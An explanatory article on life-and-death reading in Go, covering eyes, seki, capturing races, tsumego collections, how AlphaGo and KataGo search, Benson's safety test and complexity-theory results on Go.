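# Life-and-death reading in Go, and why exact tactical calculation is hard for machines

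## How stones live and die in Go

Go is a board game for two players, Black and White, who take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of it than the opponent. People in China were playing it more than 2,500 years ago, and according to a 2016 survey, more than 20 million people play it, most of them in East Asia. The rules are short, but it is often difficult to tell whether the opponent can capture a given group of stones. Players call this the question of life and death. They answer it by reading, which means following each move, each reply and each reply to that until the result is clear. For a long time, computer programs were much worse at this than good human players. The best programs are now stronger than professionals over a whole game, but they still misjudge some groups that an ordinary club player would get right.

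### Stones, liberties and capture

Players place stones on the points where the lines cross. The standard 19×19 board has 361 of these points. Black plays first. Once placed, a stone never moves, but the opponent may capture and remove it. A player who sees no useful move may pass.

A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. A stone in the middle of the board starts with four, a stone on the edge with three and a stone in the corner with two. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a block and share their liberties, but diagonal contact does not count. (The British Go Association's *How to Play* calls a block a "string".) When the opponent fills a block's last liberty, the whole block comes off the board. A group is one or more blocks of the same colour that will live or die together.

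Two kinds of move are illegal. The first is suicide, a move that leaves the player's own stones without a liberty. The order of events matters, and Matthews, in *Sufficient but not necessary*, an article for older school students, spells it out as one would for a computer. The player places the new stone, removes any enemy block that now has no liberty, and only then checks whether the new stone's own block has a liberty. If it has none, the move is illegal. So a player may put a stone on a completely surrounded point if it captures something.

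The other illegal move arises in a ko, a shape in which two single stones could capture each other for ever. In this diagram X is Black, O is White, and the other marks are empty points:

```
. X O .
X O * O
. X O .
```

Black plays at the star and captures the white stone to its left. The new black stone now has one liberty, the point where the white stone was. If White played there, White would capture the black stone and restore the earlier position, and Black could start again. The ko rule therefore forbids White to recapture immediately. White has to play somewhere else first, and will usually choose a ko threat, a move that will do serious damage unless Black answers it. If Black answers, White may retake the ko, and Black then needs a threat. The outcome of a ko can therefore depend on stones at the far side of the board, so a human or machine cannot always settle a local fight by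 looking only at the local stones.

### Two eyes, and a false one

An eye is an empty space enclosed by a group, which the opponent cannot fill without first removing the group's other liberties. The bottom row of each diagram is the edge of the board:

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O     two eyes
O X a X b X O
```

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X O O     one eye and a false eye
O X a X b X O
```

In the upper diagram, White surrounds a single black block with two liberties, a and b. To capture the block, White must fill both points. A white stone at a would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because b is still open, so the move is suicide. The same is true of b, so White would need to play both at once. Black never has to fill either point, since passing is always legal, so the block is safe for the rest of the game even if Black ignores it.

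In the lower diagram, a white stone diagonally above b changes the result. The black stone at the right end of the bottom row no longer touches the others along a line, so it is a separate block, and b is its last liberty. White may play at b because the move captures that stone. This leaves the large black block with one liberty, a, and White's next move there captures the whole block. The ko rule prevents Black from recapturing at once. A ko threat might give Black some time, but it cannot produce a second eye, and filling b beforehand saves the stone only by giving up the eye. Players call a point like b a false eye. *How to Play Go*, from the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's organisation of professional players, warns beginners about a similar pattern, in which White plays into what looks like an eye and captures three stones.

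A single large eye is not enough to save a group. Suppose Black's only eye is a space of N points in which Black can no longer make two eyes. White fills all but one of the points. Black must then capture those stones or lose the group, and the capture leaves a space of N − 1 points, into which White plays again. Matthews points out that the number of moves White needs grows with the square of N. White must also choose the shape of the stones inside carefully, since a bad shape gives Black room for two eyes after the capture. In a real game, players who agree that the group is dead do not play this out. They leave the group on the board and remove it when they count the score. If they disagree, they play on until the matter is clear.

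Finished eyes like those in the upper diagram are uncommon in the middle of a game. More often, a group has some space in which it might make two eyes. Matthews puts the question of whether such a group is alive in logical form: for each attack, does the group have a reply that saves it? Showing that the group is dead requires finding one attack that beats every reply, and the rules give no shortcut for showing either result.

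### Seki, races and status

Two eyes are enough for life, but some groups survive without them. In the next diagram assume that the outer stones of both colours are already safe:

```
O O X X X
O X O O X
O X a O X
O X b O X
```

The three black stones in the second column and the four white stones to their right have no eyes, and the two blocks share their only liberties, a and b. If Black plays at a, both blocks have only b left, and White captures the black stones by playing there. If White plays first, Black captures the white stones in the same way. Neither side can move without losing its stones, so both blocks stay on the board until the end of the game, a position called seki. A group that cannot make two eyes is therefore not always dead, and a program that assumes it is will get some positions wrong.

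Seki is one possible outcome of a capturing race, a fight between two opposing groups that both lack two eyes and cannot escape. Each side tries to fill the other's liberties first. In the simplest races, counting liberties is enough to tell who will win. If each group has four, whoever moves first wins.

A group's status is the result of the local fight with best play on both sides. A group is alive if it survives even when the opponent moves first, and dead if the opponent can capture it even when its owner moves first. In many positions, the result depends on who moves first. The British Go Association gives the example of a black group with one decisive point, where a black stone makes two eyes and a white stone permanently prevents them. The status may also depend on ko, in which case the group lives only if its owner wins the ko, and that depends on the threats available elsewhere.

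### Life-and-death problems

A life-and-death problem, or tsumego, is a set position in which one side must save or capture a group. By convention the problem does not state how many moves the solution takes, and in modern problems the threatened group usually cannot escape into the open board. Players have collected such positions for centuries. The National Diet Library of Japan dates the oldest surviving guide to Go to China's Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) and the second oldest, the *Xuanxuan Qijing*, to 1349. The *Xuanxuan Qijing* traditionally has 347 problems, and the American Go E-Journal's *BadukTV Releases New Translation of Chinese Classic Book* (2014) ranks it among the most influential collections in the game's history. In Japan, Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, head of one of the hereditary Go schools, completed the *Igo Hatsuyoron* in 1713. According to Igo Hatsuyôron 120, a website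 devoted to a single problem from the book, it holds 183 problems for training the school's best students, and the school kept it secret from nearly everyone else. In modern times, the professional Cho Chikun has produced an encyclopedia of almost three thousand problems, which the problem site Tsumego Hero's *Life & Death* draws on. Each problem in the encyclopedia's advanced part should take a strong amateur a few minutes. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, by Shih, Wu and colleagues, takes seven test positions from Cho's *Life and Death Dictionary*.

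### How a modern Go program works

In principle, a computer could settle any Go position by trying every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game. That gives roughly 250 to the power of 150 possible sequences, a number with some 360 digits. The program the paper describes, AlphaGo, built at the company DeepMind, reduced the search with two neural networks, large adjustable functions that learn from examples.

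The policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, so the search can concentrate on a few candidates. AlphaGo's first policy network learned from 30 million positions from games on an internet server, and it predicted the human expert's move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop long before the end of the game. DeepMind trained it on another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. An earlier attempt used many positions from each game and failed because the network memorised the results.

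Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. It builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating a short cycle, and each pass through a position counts as one visit:

1. Starting from the current position, the program walks down the tree. At each step it prefers moves that have done well so far, with a bonus for moves that the policy network likes and the search has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and asks the networks for move probabilities and a value.
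3. It carries the value back up the path and updates the average result of every move on the way.
4. When the time or the allotted number of visits runs out, it usually plays the move with the most visits.

AlphaGo also played a fast, crude game from each new position to the end, called a rollout, and averaged the result with the network's estimate. Its successors dropped this step. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes a version that used a single network for both moves and values. It taught itself without human games, starting from random play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) generalised the method to other games under the name AlphaZero.

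The training loop is simple to state. The program plays games against itself, choosing every move by search. For each position it records π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and z, the final result of the game. It then adjusts the network, whose outputs are move probabilities p and a value v, to make the following quantity small:

(z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

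The first term pushes the value towards the actual result, and the second pushes the move probabilities towards the search's choices. Since the search usually plays better than the network alone, the network improves, which makes the next round of searches better.

Most of the research on life and death now uses KataGo because its code and trained networks are open to anyone. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo passed the final strength of an earlier open program, ELF OpenGo, with about a fiftieth of the computation, in 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Later networks trained for over 15,000 processor-days, compared with 513 for the original run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) still treats KataGo as its closest practical model.

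Wu gives the rule by which KataGo picks a move c during the search. It takes the move with the highest value of

V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average result of the move so far, P(c) its probability according to the policy network, N(c) the number of visits it has had and N the total for all the moves in that position. For a move that the search has not yet tried, the bonus is proportional to P(c) times the square root of N. A move that the network thinks ten times less likely thus needs a hundred times as many visits in total before it earns the same bonus. In ordinary play this is an excellent economy. In a life-and-death problem, where the only solution may be a move that looks absurd, it can be an expensive one. Wu met a version of the difficulty in training. KataGo adds random noise to the probabilities so that the search will try unexpected moves, but in informal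 tests a good move found this way could look bad at first, and the search abandoned it. His remedy was to force a minimum number of visits on each such move during training.

No part of AlphaZero works out the status of a group directly. Its value estimate is for the whole game, so a dead group affects it only through the expected result. KataGo comes closer because its network also predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end. Wu added this output to speed up learning. After a loss, the network gets direct feedback on which areas it predicted wrongly, instead of only the result. Users can also read the output as a prediction of which groups will survive, but it is a learned estimate and doesn't come from checking every attack against every reply.

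Programs in the AlphaGo family have been stronger than professionals over whole games since 2016–17. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in the match that Silver, Huang and colleagues reported, and in March 2016 a stronger version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In 2017 another version beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

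Players have also used Go programs to study the old problem books. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyoron* is reputed to be the hardest Go problem ever composed, and professionals had not solved it. Three amateurs from Germany and the United Kingdom trained KataGo specially on this position for 11 months and announced a probable solution on Igo Hatsuyôron 120 in February 2022. Its main line is 205 moves long, and White wins by a point. KataGo settled on that line in under four months and kept preferring it for the next seven, even when the three pushed it to explore alternatives. They acknowledge that it may still have missed a crucial move.

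## What reading a position requires

To read a position is to build a tree of moves. The tree starts from the stones on the board, branches at every choice and ends where the result is no longer in doubt. Proving that a group lives or dies takes only a part of it, which computer scientists call a solution tree. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games*, set out what that part must contain. If the solver is the side trying to reach the goal, whether by saving the group or by killing it, the conditions are these:

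- Where the solver is to move, the tree contains one move that works.
- Where the opponent is to move, the tree contains every legal move, and the solver wins after each of them.
- Every line ends in a position where the solver has reached the goal.

*Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023) applies the same definition to two-player games in general. In both papers, the solver's turns are OR-nodes, because the solver needs only one move that works, and the opponent's turns are AND-nodes, because the solver must have an answer to every reply.

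So a reader needs to find only one good move for the solver at each turn, but overlooking a single good reply for the opponent invalidates the proof. To guard against this, manuals for players recommend following the obvious moves until one side fails, then going back to that side's last choice and trying something else, and stepping back one choice further only when every alternative has failed.

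The same difference explains how a good problem book can be wrong. The writer needs only one solution tree to show that a first move works, but must also refute every other first move to show that it is the only one. In one problem from Cho's *Life and Death Dictionary*, White has to live and may need to sacrifice four stones. The book gives a single correct first move, but Shih and colleagues ran their programs on the problem and found a second, which adds liberties to two white stones on the left and then attacks the black stones from the inside.

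### Three points in a row

The smallest interesting case is a sealed black group with three empty points in a row. As before, X is Black, O is White, the bottom row is the edge of the board, and the outer white stones are safe:

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X X O
O X a b c X O
```

If Black moves first, Black plays b. This gives the two-eyed group of the previous section. The solution tree is a single move long.

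If White moves first, White also plays b. Now White is the solver, and the tree has to cover everything Black might do, including playing elsewhere:

```
White b
   Black a ............... White c captures the group
   Black c ............... White a captures the group
   Black elsewhere ....... White a
      Black elsewhere ....... White c captures the group
      Black c, taking two ... White a
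         Black elsewhere ....... White b captures the group
         Black b, taking one ... White a captures the group
```

Black's group dies in all five lines. In the first two, Black fills one of the group's last two liberties and White takes the other. In the longest, Black captures White's stones twice, and each time the space left is one point smaller.

White has to start in the middle, at b. If White plays a, Black plays b, which captures the white stone and leaves Black with eyes at a and c. Black must also start at b, because a black stone at a or c leaves only two adjacent points, and White can then kill the group. Players call b the vital point.

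### Four points and more

A fourth point in the row makes the group safe:

```
. O O O O O O .
O X X X X X X O
O X a b c d X O
```

There are now two middle points, b and c, and if White plays one, Black plays the other. If White starts at a or d, Black captures the stone by playing next to it and again has two eyes. Black can therefore leave this group alone until White attacks it.

Four points in a square give the opposite result:

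```
O O O O O O
O X X X X O
O X a b X O
O X c d X O
O X X X X O
O O O O O O
```

This group is dead even if Black moves first. If Black plays a, the remaining points b, d and c form a bent line of three with d in the middle, and White plays d. The rest follows the tree above. The other three starting points are the same by symmetry, so no first move saves Black, and White does not need to move first to kill the group.

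How the points in an eye space connect matters more than how many there are. According to the manual of GNU Go, a free Go program, the fight inside an eye space depends only on which points are adjacent. Four connected points can be arranged in five ways. The straight line, the L and the zigzag are all a single path of four points, differing only in their bends, and all are alive. The square is a closed loop, and it is dead. In the fifth shape, the pyramid, one point touches the other three, and the group lives if its owner plays there first and dies if the opponent does.

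A few larger shapes also have a vital point, which is always the one that touches the most others. The five-point shapes are the cross and the "bulky five", a square with one point attached. The six-point shape is the "rabbity six", a square with two extra points touching the same corner. Players learn these by heart. The corner of the board can change whether a shape is alive, because the corner point has only two neighbours. A two-by-three rectangle is alive elsewhere, but an attacker who moves first can kill it in the corner if the group has no outside liberties.

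### How the work grows

These examples are small enough to check by hand, but with ten empty points, the players could fill the space in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 different orders. A solution tree is far smaller because it needs only one correct move for the solver at each turn. If the solver moves first, only the opponent's choices multiply, giving 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 lines. Finding a solution is much harder than checking one because the searcher does not know in advance which moves are right and must follow many wrong ones far enough to see that they fail.

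Both figures leave out captures. Because captures reopen points, the longest line in the three-point example has six moves. The figures also leave out passes and moves elsewhere on the board, which a complete proof has to account for.

Wolf and Pratola measured the growth another way in *A library of eyes in Go, II*. They listed every eye that a single block can enclose, with every legal arrangement of stones inside, and counted rotations and reflections of a position as one. They found 1,938 positions with five interior points and 199,169,127 with eleven, and each extra point multiplies the number by six or seven. Most of the large eyes are easy to read, since a large eye is usually alive whatever the attacker plays. But in about 2.5% of the eleven-point eyes, or nearly five million positions, a player has to find the right move. Real groups are often harder, because they consist of several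 blocks that the opponent may be able to cut apart.

### A race decided by one liberty

In much of Go, a rough estimate is good enough. Misjudging the size of an area by one point is only a one-point error, but an equally small error in a capturing race can lose the whole group.

*Counting Liberties* (Fukuda, 1969), an article by a professional player, describes a race between seven black stones with four liberties and three white stones with three. Black is ahead and can play elsewhere until White starts to attack. If Black had one fewer liberty, whoever moved first would win. With two fewer, Black would lose even when moving first. The three positions may differ by only a stone or two, so someone going by general appearance could easily judge them all the same way.

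Counting is harder when a group has a large eye. As in the previous section, White captures a black group with a single eye of n points by filling it again and again, and each time Black's capture leaves it one point smaller. In the first round White plays n − 1 moves inside the eye, and only the last forces Black to answer. Black can use the other n − 2 turns to fill White's liberties elsewhere. If L(n) is the number of liberties the eye is worth, then

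L(n) = L(n − 1) + (n − 2)

An eye of three points is worth three liberties. Building up from there gives

L(n) = (n² − 3n)/2 + 3

or 3, 5, 8 and 12 liberties for eyes of three, four, five and six points. The formula holds only if the attacker's stones keep a killing shape throughout, so that no capture gives the defender room for two eyes. Fukuda gives the same four numbers as a table to memorise and plays out the five-point case. The attacker finally captures the group at move 23. By then the defender has had seven free turns, so the eye was worth eight liberties.

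Enemy stones already inside the eye are subtracted from this total. The study notes *capturing races* give the example of a seven-point eye that contains two enemy stones. An empty seven-point eye is worth 17 liberties, and the attacker has already made two of the necessary moves, so this one is worth 15. A beginner would count only the five empty points.

The notes therefore define a group's liberties, for the purpose of a race, as the net number of moves the opponent needs to capture it. This can be more than the number of empty points next to the group. *Counting liberties in Go capturing races* (Nakamura, 2009) gives a position in which a white block has three adjacent empty points, but if Black just fills them, White captures five of the attacking stones and escapes. Black must first play a protective move, so the block has four liberties. The count can also be lower than the number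 of empty points, because if the attacker can fill one with a threat that the defender must answer, the two moves cancel out and add nothing to the net count.

Liberties that both groups share need separate treatment, since a player who fills one also takes a liberty from their own group. Nakamura gives the computer scientist Martin Müller's rule for simple races. Let D be the attacker's outside liberties minus the defender's, and S the number of shared liberties. If neither side has an eye and S is at least 1, an attacker who moves first wins when D is at least S − 1. In the seki diagram in the previous section, D is 0 and S is 2, so the attacker is one liberty short whichever side attacks. If the defender has an eye, D must be at least S. Müller's *A Generalized Framework for Analyzing Capturing Races in Go* explains that the attacker may take the last point of an eye only when it is the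 block's last liberty. The attacker must therefore fill every shared liberty first, losing one of their own each time.

Rules like these settle many races without a search, but only once the players can no longer gain or destroy liberties. Nakamura constructs a race that covers the whole board and splits into 13 separate regions, and thinks it may stump even strong professionals. Only one first move wins for Black. The fighting lasts until Black's move 27, when Black has 22 liberties and White has 21.

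### Moves that look wrong

A reader who considers only sensible-looking moves will miss many solutions. The most common surprise is a sacrifice inside the opponent's eye space, called nakade in Japanese. White's first move in the three-point example is a nakade. Black may well capture the stone at b, but doing so uses up Black's space. Whether the sacrifice works depends on its shape. A defender who captures four stones in a row has a living shape, but if the four stones form a pyramid, the attacker can play back at the vital point and kill.

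*Nakade & Ishi-no-shita* (Hunter, 2001) shows a game in which one move decided whether White's group in the top left corner died. White took the point and made the position a seki. If Black had played there instead, the black stones inside White's space would have formed a pyramid of four, which Black could have enlarged to a bulky five to kill the group. The automatic scoring system wrongly counted the white stones as dead.

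Under-the-stones play, or ishinoshita, goes a step further. A player lets the opponent capture some stones and then plays on the points they have left. In the left-hand diagram, White is to move and Black's four stones on the right have only one liberty, a:

```
  before                    after White a

. . . . O O . . .         . . . . O O . . .
. O O O X X O O .         . O O O X X O O .
O X X X X O X X O         O X X X X O b . O
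O X . . X a X X O         O X . . X O c d O
```

Black has one eye on the left and needs another. White plays a, capturing the four black stones and threatening to connect the two white stones in the middle to safety at b. Black plays b first, in the space the captured stones left. If White plays c, Black plays d and captures three stones. If White plays anywhere else, Black plays c and captures two. Either way, the space where the white stones stood becomes the second eye. Black must play b rather than c, because after Black c, White connects at b and Black's group is dead.

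A player who stops reading when the four stones are captured will judge this group dead. Go4Go's *The Under the Stones tesuji (1)* describes two patterns, in which the sacrificed stones form a square or a twisted four, and says that both can arise in real games. Such plays are rare among professionals, according to Go4Go's *The Under the Stones tesuji (2)*, and experts can overlook them. In a game broadcast on Japanese television, Imamura Toshiya, a professional of the top rank (9 dan), tried to gain one extra point near the end and missed the danger inside his own territory. Neural networks still miss some of these plays too.

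Some groups live because the move the attacker needs is illegal. In the row of four, after White b and Black c, White would like to play at a, but the move is suicide while Black still has a liberty at d. Illegal moves also shorten proofs. In a worked example by Shih and colleagues, the attacker has three empty points to try inside the area that the defender's main answer secures, but one is suicide, so only two need refuting. However, an illegal move may become legal once the attacker has filled the group's other liberties. The reader has to track every liberty through the whole sequence, because one stone elsewhere around the group may decide whether the attacker's move is still illegal.

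### Answers that depend on ko

In many positions "alive" or "dead" is an incomplete answer, so Wolf and Pratola record how many ko threats the weaker side would need to win. In some of their eleven-point eyes, the attacker can kill only with three ko threats elsewhere. The best move can also depend on the number of outside liberties, so a reader who remembers the right move from a nearly identical position could easily play the wrong one. In one position, two attacking moves are equally good if the group has one or two outside liberties. With three, the attacker needs two ko threats after the first move but only one after the second. With four, the second move fails, while the first leads to a ko for which the attacker needs three threats.

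The best-known case is a corner position called the bent four. Only the attacker can sensibly start the ko, and the attacker can wait to do so until they have removed the defender's ko threats one by one, so players commonly regard the defender's group as dead. But the attacker cannot remove some threats, such as those that come from a seki. The result then depends on the kind of threats on the board as well as their number, and a player cannot learn this by reading the corner alone.

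### Ladders

Ko threats are one way for distant stones to affect a local fight. The ladder is another, and every player meets it early. In this diagram, Black plays the odd numbers and White the even ones, starting from a white stone with two liberties:

```
. X X . . . .
X O 2 3 . . .
. 1 4 6 7 . .
. . 5 8 . . .
. . . . . . .
```

Black 1 leaves the white stone with a single liberty. White tries to escape by extending to 2, which gives the block two liberties. Black 3 takes one of them, so White must extend again, and the same thing happens after Black 5 and Black 7. The chase runs diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge, where White has nowhere left to extend and Black captures the whole block.

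If a white stone already stands on the path, the ladder fails. White's running stones join it and gain an extra liberty, so Black can no longer threaten immediate capture. Black is left with weak stones on both sides of the path, and White can attack many of them two at a time, so a ladder is worth starting only if it works.

A ladder that begins near one corner can take more than sixty moves to reach the opposite side of the board. Reading it is easier for a person than it sounds, because each move forces the next and an experienced player can look along the diagonal for stones in the way. A program that searches move by move has to follow the whole sequence, and if it stops early, it finds only that the white block keeps escaping. Neural networks also misjudge some ladders, and specially constructed ones are difficult enough to be used in proofs about the complexity of Go. If a black group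 can make its second eye only by capturing the white stone in the diagram, its life may depend on a single white stone fifteen lines away.

Stones elsewhere on the board can affect a fight without lying in its path. Three of Nakamura's problems have the same upper half, with Black to play and win a race. The only winning move is in the upper left in the first problem and in the upper right in the second, while in the third both moves win. The problems differ only in the lower half, where White has different ways to gain liberties.

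## Positions settled by a rule, and proofs that the general case is hard

Some groups are so secure that a fixed procedure can establish their safety without trying any moves. The computer scientist David Benson published the best-known procedure of this kind in 1976, in *Life in the Game of Go*. At the other extreme, researchers have constructed positions so intricate that, as the board grows, no fast procedure can settle them all. Ordinary life-and-death problems lie between these extremes.

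### Benson's test

Benson's definition is strict. A set of black blocks is unconditionally alive if White cannot capture any of them even by playing any number of moves in a row while Black passes. His test, which Shih and colleagues summarise, works like this for Black:

1. List the black blocks, and list the regions, meaning the connected areas of points that hold no black stone. A region may contain empty points, white stones or both.
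2. Call a region vital to a block if every empty point in the region is next to that block.
3. Drop every block that has fewer than two vital regions.
4. Drop every region that borders a dropped block.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

The blocks that remain are exactly the unconditionally alive ones. In this example, the left and bottom edges of the diagram are edges of the board:

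```
O O O .
X X O O
X b X O
a X X O
```

Black has two blocks of three stones each that touch only diagonally. The three regions are the point a, the point b and everything outside. Both a and b are next to both blocks, so each block has two vital regions and there is nothing to drop. Black's stones are safe even though no line joins the two blocks.

To see why the test works, suppose White is about to make the first capture of one of the remaining blocks. That block has a single liberty left. Since it has two vital regions, and every empty point in them is one of its liberties, at least one region must already be full of white stones. But black blocks still on the board surround those stones, so the stones have no liberties, and White could not have filled the region legally.

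The repetition in step 5 is what catches false eyes. Here is the group from the opening section again, with the bottom row as the edge of the board:

```
. O O O O O .
O X X X X O O
O X a X b X O
```

At first the large black block has two vital regions, a and b. The single black stone to the right of b has only one, so step 3 drops the stone. Step 4 then drops b, which borders that stone. This leaves the large block with only a, so the next round drops the block.

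A group can fail the test and still be alive in the ordinary sense. The sealed group with four empty points in a row, from the previous section, fails because it has only one vital region. It lives only because Black can answer White's attack. Under Benson's definition Black never answers, so two white stones on the middle points kill the group. Groups that survive by seki or through a ko usually fail too. Even so, in the solver that Shih and colleagues built, the defender succeeds only by achieving unconditional life.

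The test proves little of the board safe, even in finished games. Niu and Müller applied it to the final positions of 31 amateur games on the full-size board in *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go*. It proved 16.9% of the points and 9.2% of the blocks safe.

### Safety when the players take turns

A more useful test lets the defender reply. Niu and Müller give each block a target of zero, one or two liberties in each region it borders. The defender must be able to answer every attack inside the region so that each block is back at its target after the reply. If a block's targets add up to at least two, the attacker can never capture it, because each attacking move removes at most one of its liberties and the defender restores the target before the next attack.

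The row of four passes this test, since it meets a target of two on its own, but the row of three does not.

A fixed rule can sometimes establish that a region meets its target; otherwise, the program has to search. The analysis is cautious. It assumes that the attacker wins every ko, and it does not recognise seki. Regions that border the same block are harder to analyse because a move in one may affect the other. Searching them together is safer, but the computation required grows quickly. In one of Niu and Müller's examples, six related regions would merge into a single region of 32 points, too large for a full search. Their program merges only regions that share more than one block, which leaves areas of 15, 14 and 3 points to search separately.

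On the same 31 positions, fixed rules for alternating play proved 25.9% of the points safe, while the full solver, with all its searches, proved 51.3%. Müller had already concluded in *Playing it Safe* that fixed rules cannot prove safety in general and that a program has to search. These rules are still useful because they let the search stop early. Randall, Wei and colleagues (2022) use newer rules this way in *Improving Search in Go Using Bounded Static Safety* to identify the winner on small boards long before the game ends.

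### Proofs of hardness

Could a cleverer rule settle everything without a search? Complexity theory gives a partial answer. It studies how the work grows with the size of the problem, so its results concern Go on boards of any size, not only 19×19. In the definitions below, "quickly" and "moderate" mean that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its cube:

- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes.
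- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

Each class includes the ones before it. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be quickly translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no quick general solution. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems have none either.

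The earliest hardness result for Go, from 1980, uses a position whose outcome depends on whether one enormous group lives. Lichtenstein and Sipser, in *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard*, start from a logical game that is PSPACE-complete. In a small example, two players settle whether there is a value of x, true or false, that makes both "x or y" and "x or not y" true for either value of y. Black chooses x, and then White chooses y. White then picks one of the two statements and challenges Black to point to a part of it that is true. Black can always win by making x true. With more variables and statements, it becomes very hard to tell who wins.

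The Go position reproduces this game on the board. Black has nearly surrounded a white group so large that its fate decides the whole game. There is one gap, and it leads into a network of narrow corridors in which almost every move is forced. If White deviates, Black captures the group, and if Black fails to answer, White connects to a living group. The players make real choices only at the junctions:

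1. For each variable, the corridor splits in two. At some splits Black decides which way the white group runs, and at others White does. The branch they take stands for "true" or "false".
2. As the group runs down a branch, Black has to place a stone at a particular point beside it.
3. After the last variable, White picks a corridor that stands for one of the statements. Black then picks a part of that statement, and the corridor leads back to the side of the matching branch.
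4. If the group has been down that branch before, Black's stone is waiting and Black captures the group. If not, White has two ways to connect to a living group, and Black can stop only one.

Black can therefore kill the group exactly when the logical statement is true. Corridors cannot cross on a flat board, so Lichtenstein and Sipser replace each crossing with a small network that has the same effect. A method that could quickly read every such position would also quickly solve every problem in PSPACE.

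This construction needs no ko. Kos make the problem harder because a fight can repeatedly return to nearly the same position. In 1983 the computer scientist J. M. Robson proved that Go under Japanese rules, which forbid immediate recapture but allow longer cycles, is EXPTIME-complete. He used a different logical game, in which White makes one variable true at each turn, Black makes one false, and neither may immediately undo the other's last move. White wins if the formula is true when it is White's turn. On the board, each variable is a ko, which is true while White holds it and false while Black does. The ban on immediate recapture prevents players from immediately undoing each other's moves.

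Zhang (2019), in *A Note on Computational Complexity of Kill-all Go*, extended both results to a version of the game in which White wins by making a single living group anywhere. The two constructions amount to huge life-and-death problems. In the one without kos, White's runaway group starts with one liberty, and the black group it is racing against has three. Zhang avoided ladders because they would have left too much open space to ensure that White could not make two eyes in the corridors.

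Marcel Crâşmaru and John Tromp proved in 2000 that deciding whether a ladder works is PSPACE-complete. In an ordinary ladder every move is forced, and a ladder cannot go round in circles, so a computer could follow it quickly. The difficulty must therefore come from positions in which other stones give the players choices.

Even a board full of settled groups can be hard to play. Wolfe (2002), in *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard*, considers endgames in which living stones separate the remaining areas. Each area is easy to analyse alone, but deciding where to play next is hard. His proof starts from a game in which the players take turns choosing numbers and one of them needs an exact total. Earlier attempts required scores too large to fit on a reasonably sized board, so Wolfe used fractions of a point, built from narrow corridors of different lengths.

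Accounts of Crâşmaru's 1998 result on life-and-death problems disagree. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) describes it as a proof of PSPACE-completeness. Zhang describes it as a proof of NP-completeness for a restricted kind of problem, in which one player always has a single good move and the other always has two. The survey *Playing Games with Algorithms* also says NP-complete. NP-completeness fits the restriction better, because if only one player has real choices, a list of those choices is enough to prove that the player succeeds. In a general life-and-death problem both sides have choices, as in Lichtenstein and Sipser's corridors.

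### What superko leaves open

Many rule sets, including the Chinese rules as written, go further than the basic ko rule and forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. This rule, called superko, guarantees that the game ends, but it can make the winner harder to determine because whether a move is legal depends on the whole history of the game.

Under superko, Robson's proof shows neither that Go is at least as hard as everything in EXPTIME nor that it is no harder, as Bob Hearn pointed out in a message to the computer-go mailing list. This left a wide gap between the known bounds, since Go was known only to be PSPACE-hard and in EXPSPACE. Robson proved that chess and checkers become EXPSPACE-complete when repetition is illegal, but his method does not work for Go.

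Bläser and Czerner made the first progress in more than 40 years on the complexity of Go under superko. Their input includes a position and the game's history, encoded as a small logical circuit that tells whether a given position has occurred before. A game can be exponentially long, so writing out all its positions could make the input enormous. With the history in this compact form, they proved that Go under superko is EXPSPACE-complete. Their starting positions can also arise through legal play, which is not true of every such construction. The complexity is still open when the input is only a position, or a position with its history written out in full.

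### Whether the theorems explain why machines struggled

None of this explains why programs were worse at reading than people. The 19×19 board has a fixed size, and Lichtenstein and Sipser concede that a large table could in principle list a winning strategy for it. Their theorem concerns the worst positions on ever larger boards, and a typical book problem looks nothing like a maze of corridors. Hearn, who had spent a good deal of time on the superko question, did not think such results were really relevant to computer Go.

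The theorems also apply to people, so they cannot explain a difference between human and machine reading. The EXPTIME result rules out any method for quickly reading every one of these positions on a board of any size, whether a person or a machine follows it.

Without a rule to cut long games short, chess and checkers generalized to boards of any size are EXPTIME-complete, as Go is under Japanese rules. Yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, when Go programs were still weak, and researchers solved ordinary 8×8 checkers in 2007. The shared complexity class therefore cannot account for the difference in how well programs played the three games.

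The results limit what rules like Benson's can do. Under Japanese rules, any test that is quick on every board must leave some positions undecided or get them wrong. Better tests can cover more groups, but some groups will always need a search.

### The largest boards solved exactly

Programs have solved Go on small empty boards, which means proving the score that Black, moving first, reaches when both sides play perfectly. A team including Erik van der Werf solved 5×5 in 2003 and found that Black takes the whole board. *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*, by van der Werf and Winands, extended the work in 2009 to nearly every rectangular board of up to 30 points. Their program used Benson's test to recognise settled areas early, but the 4×7 board still took more than ten days.

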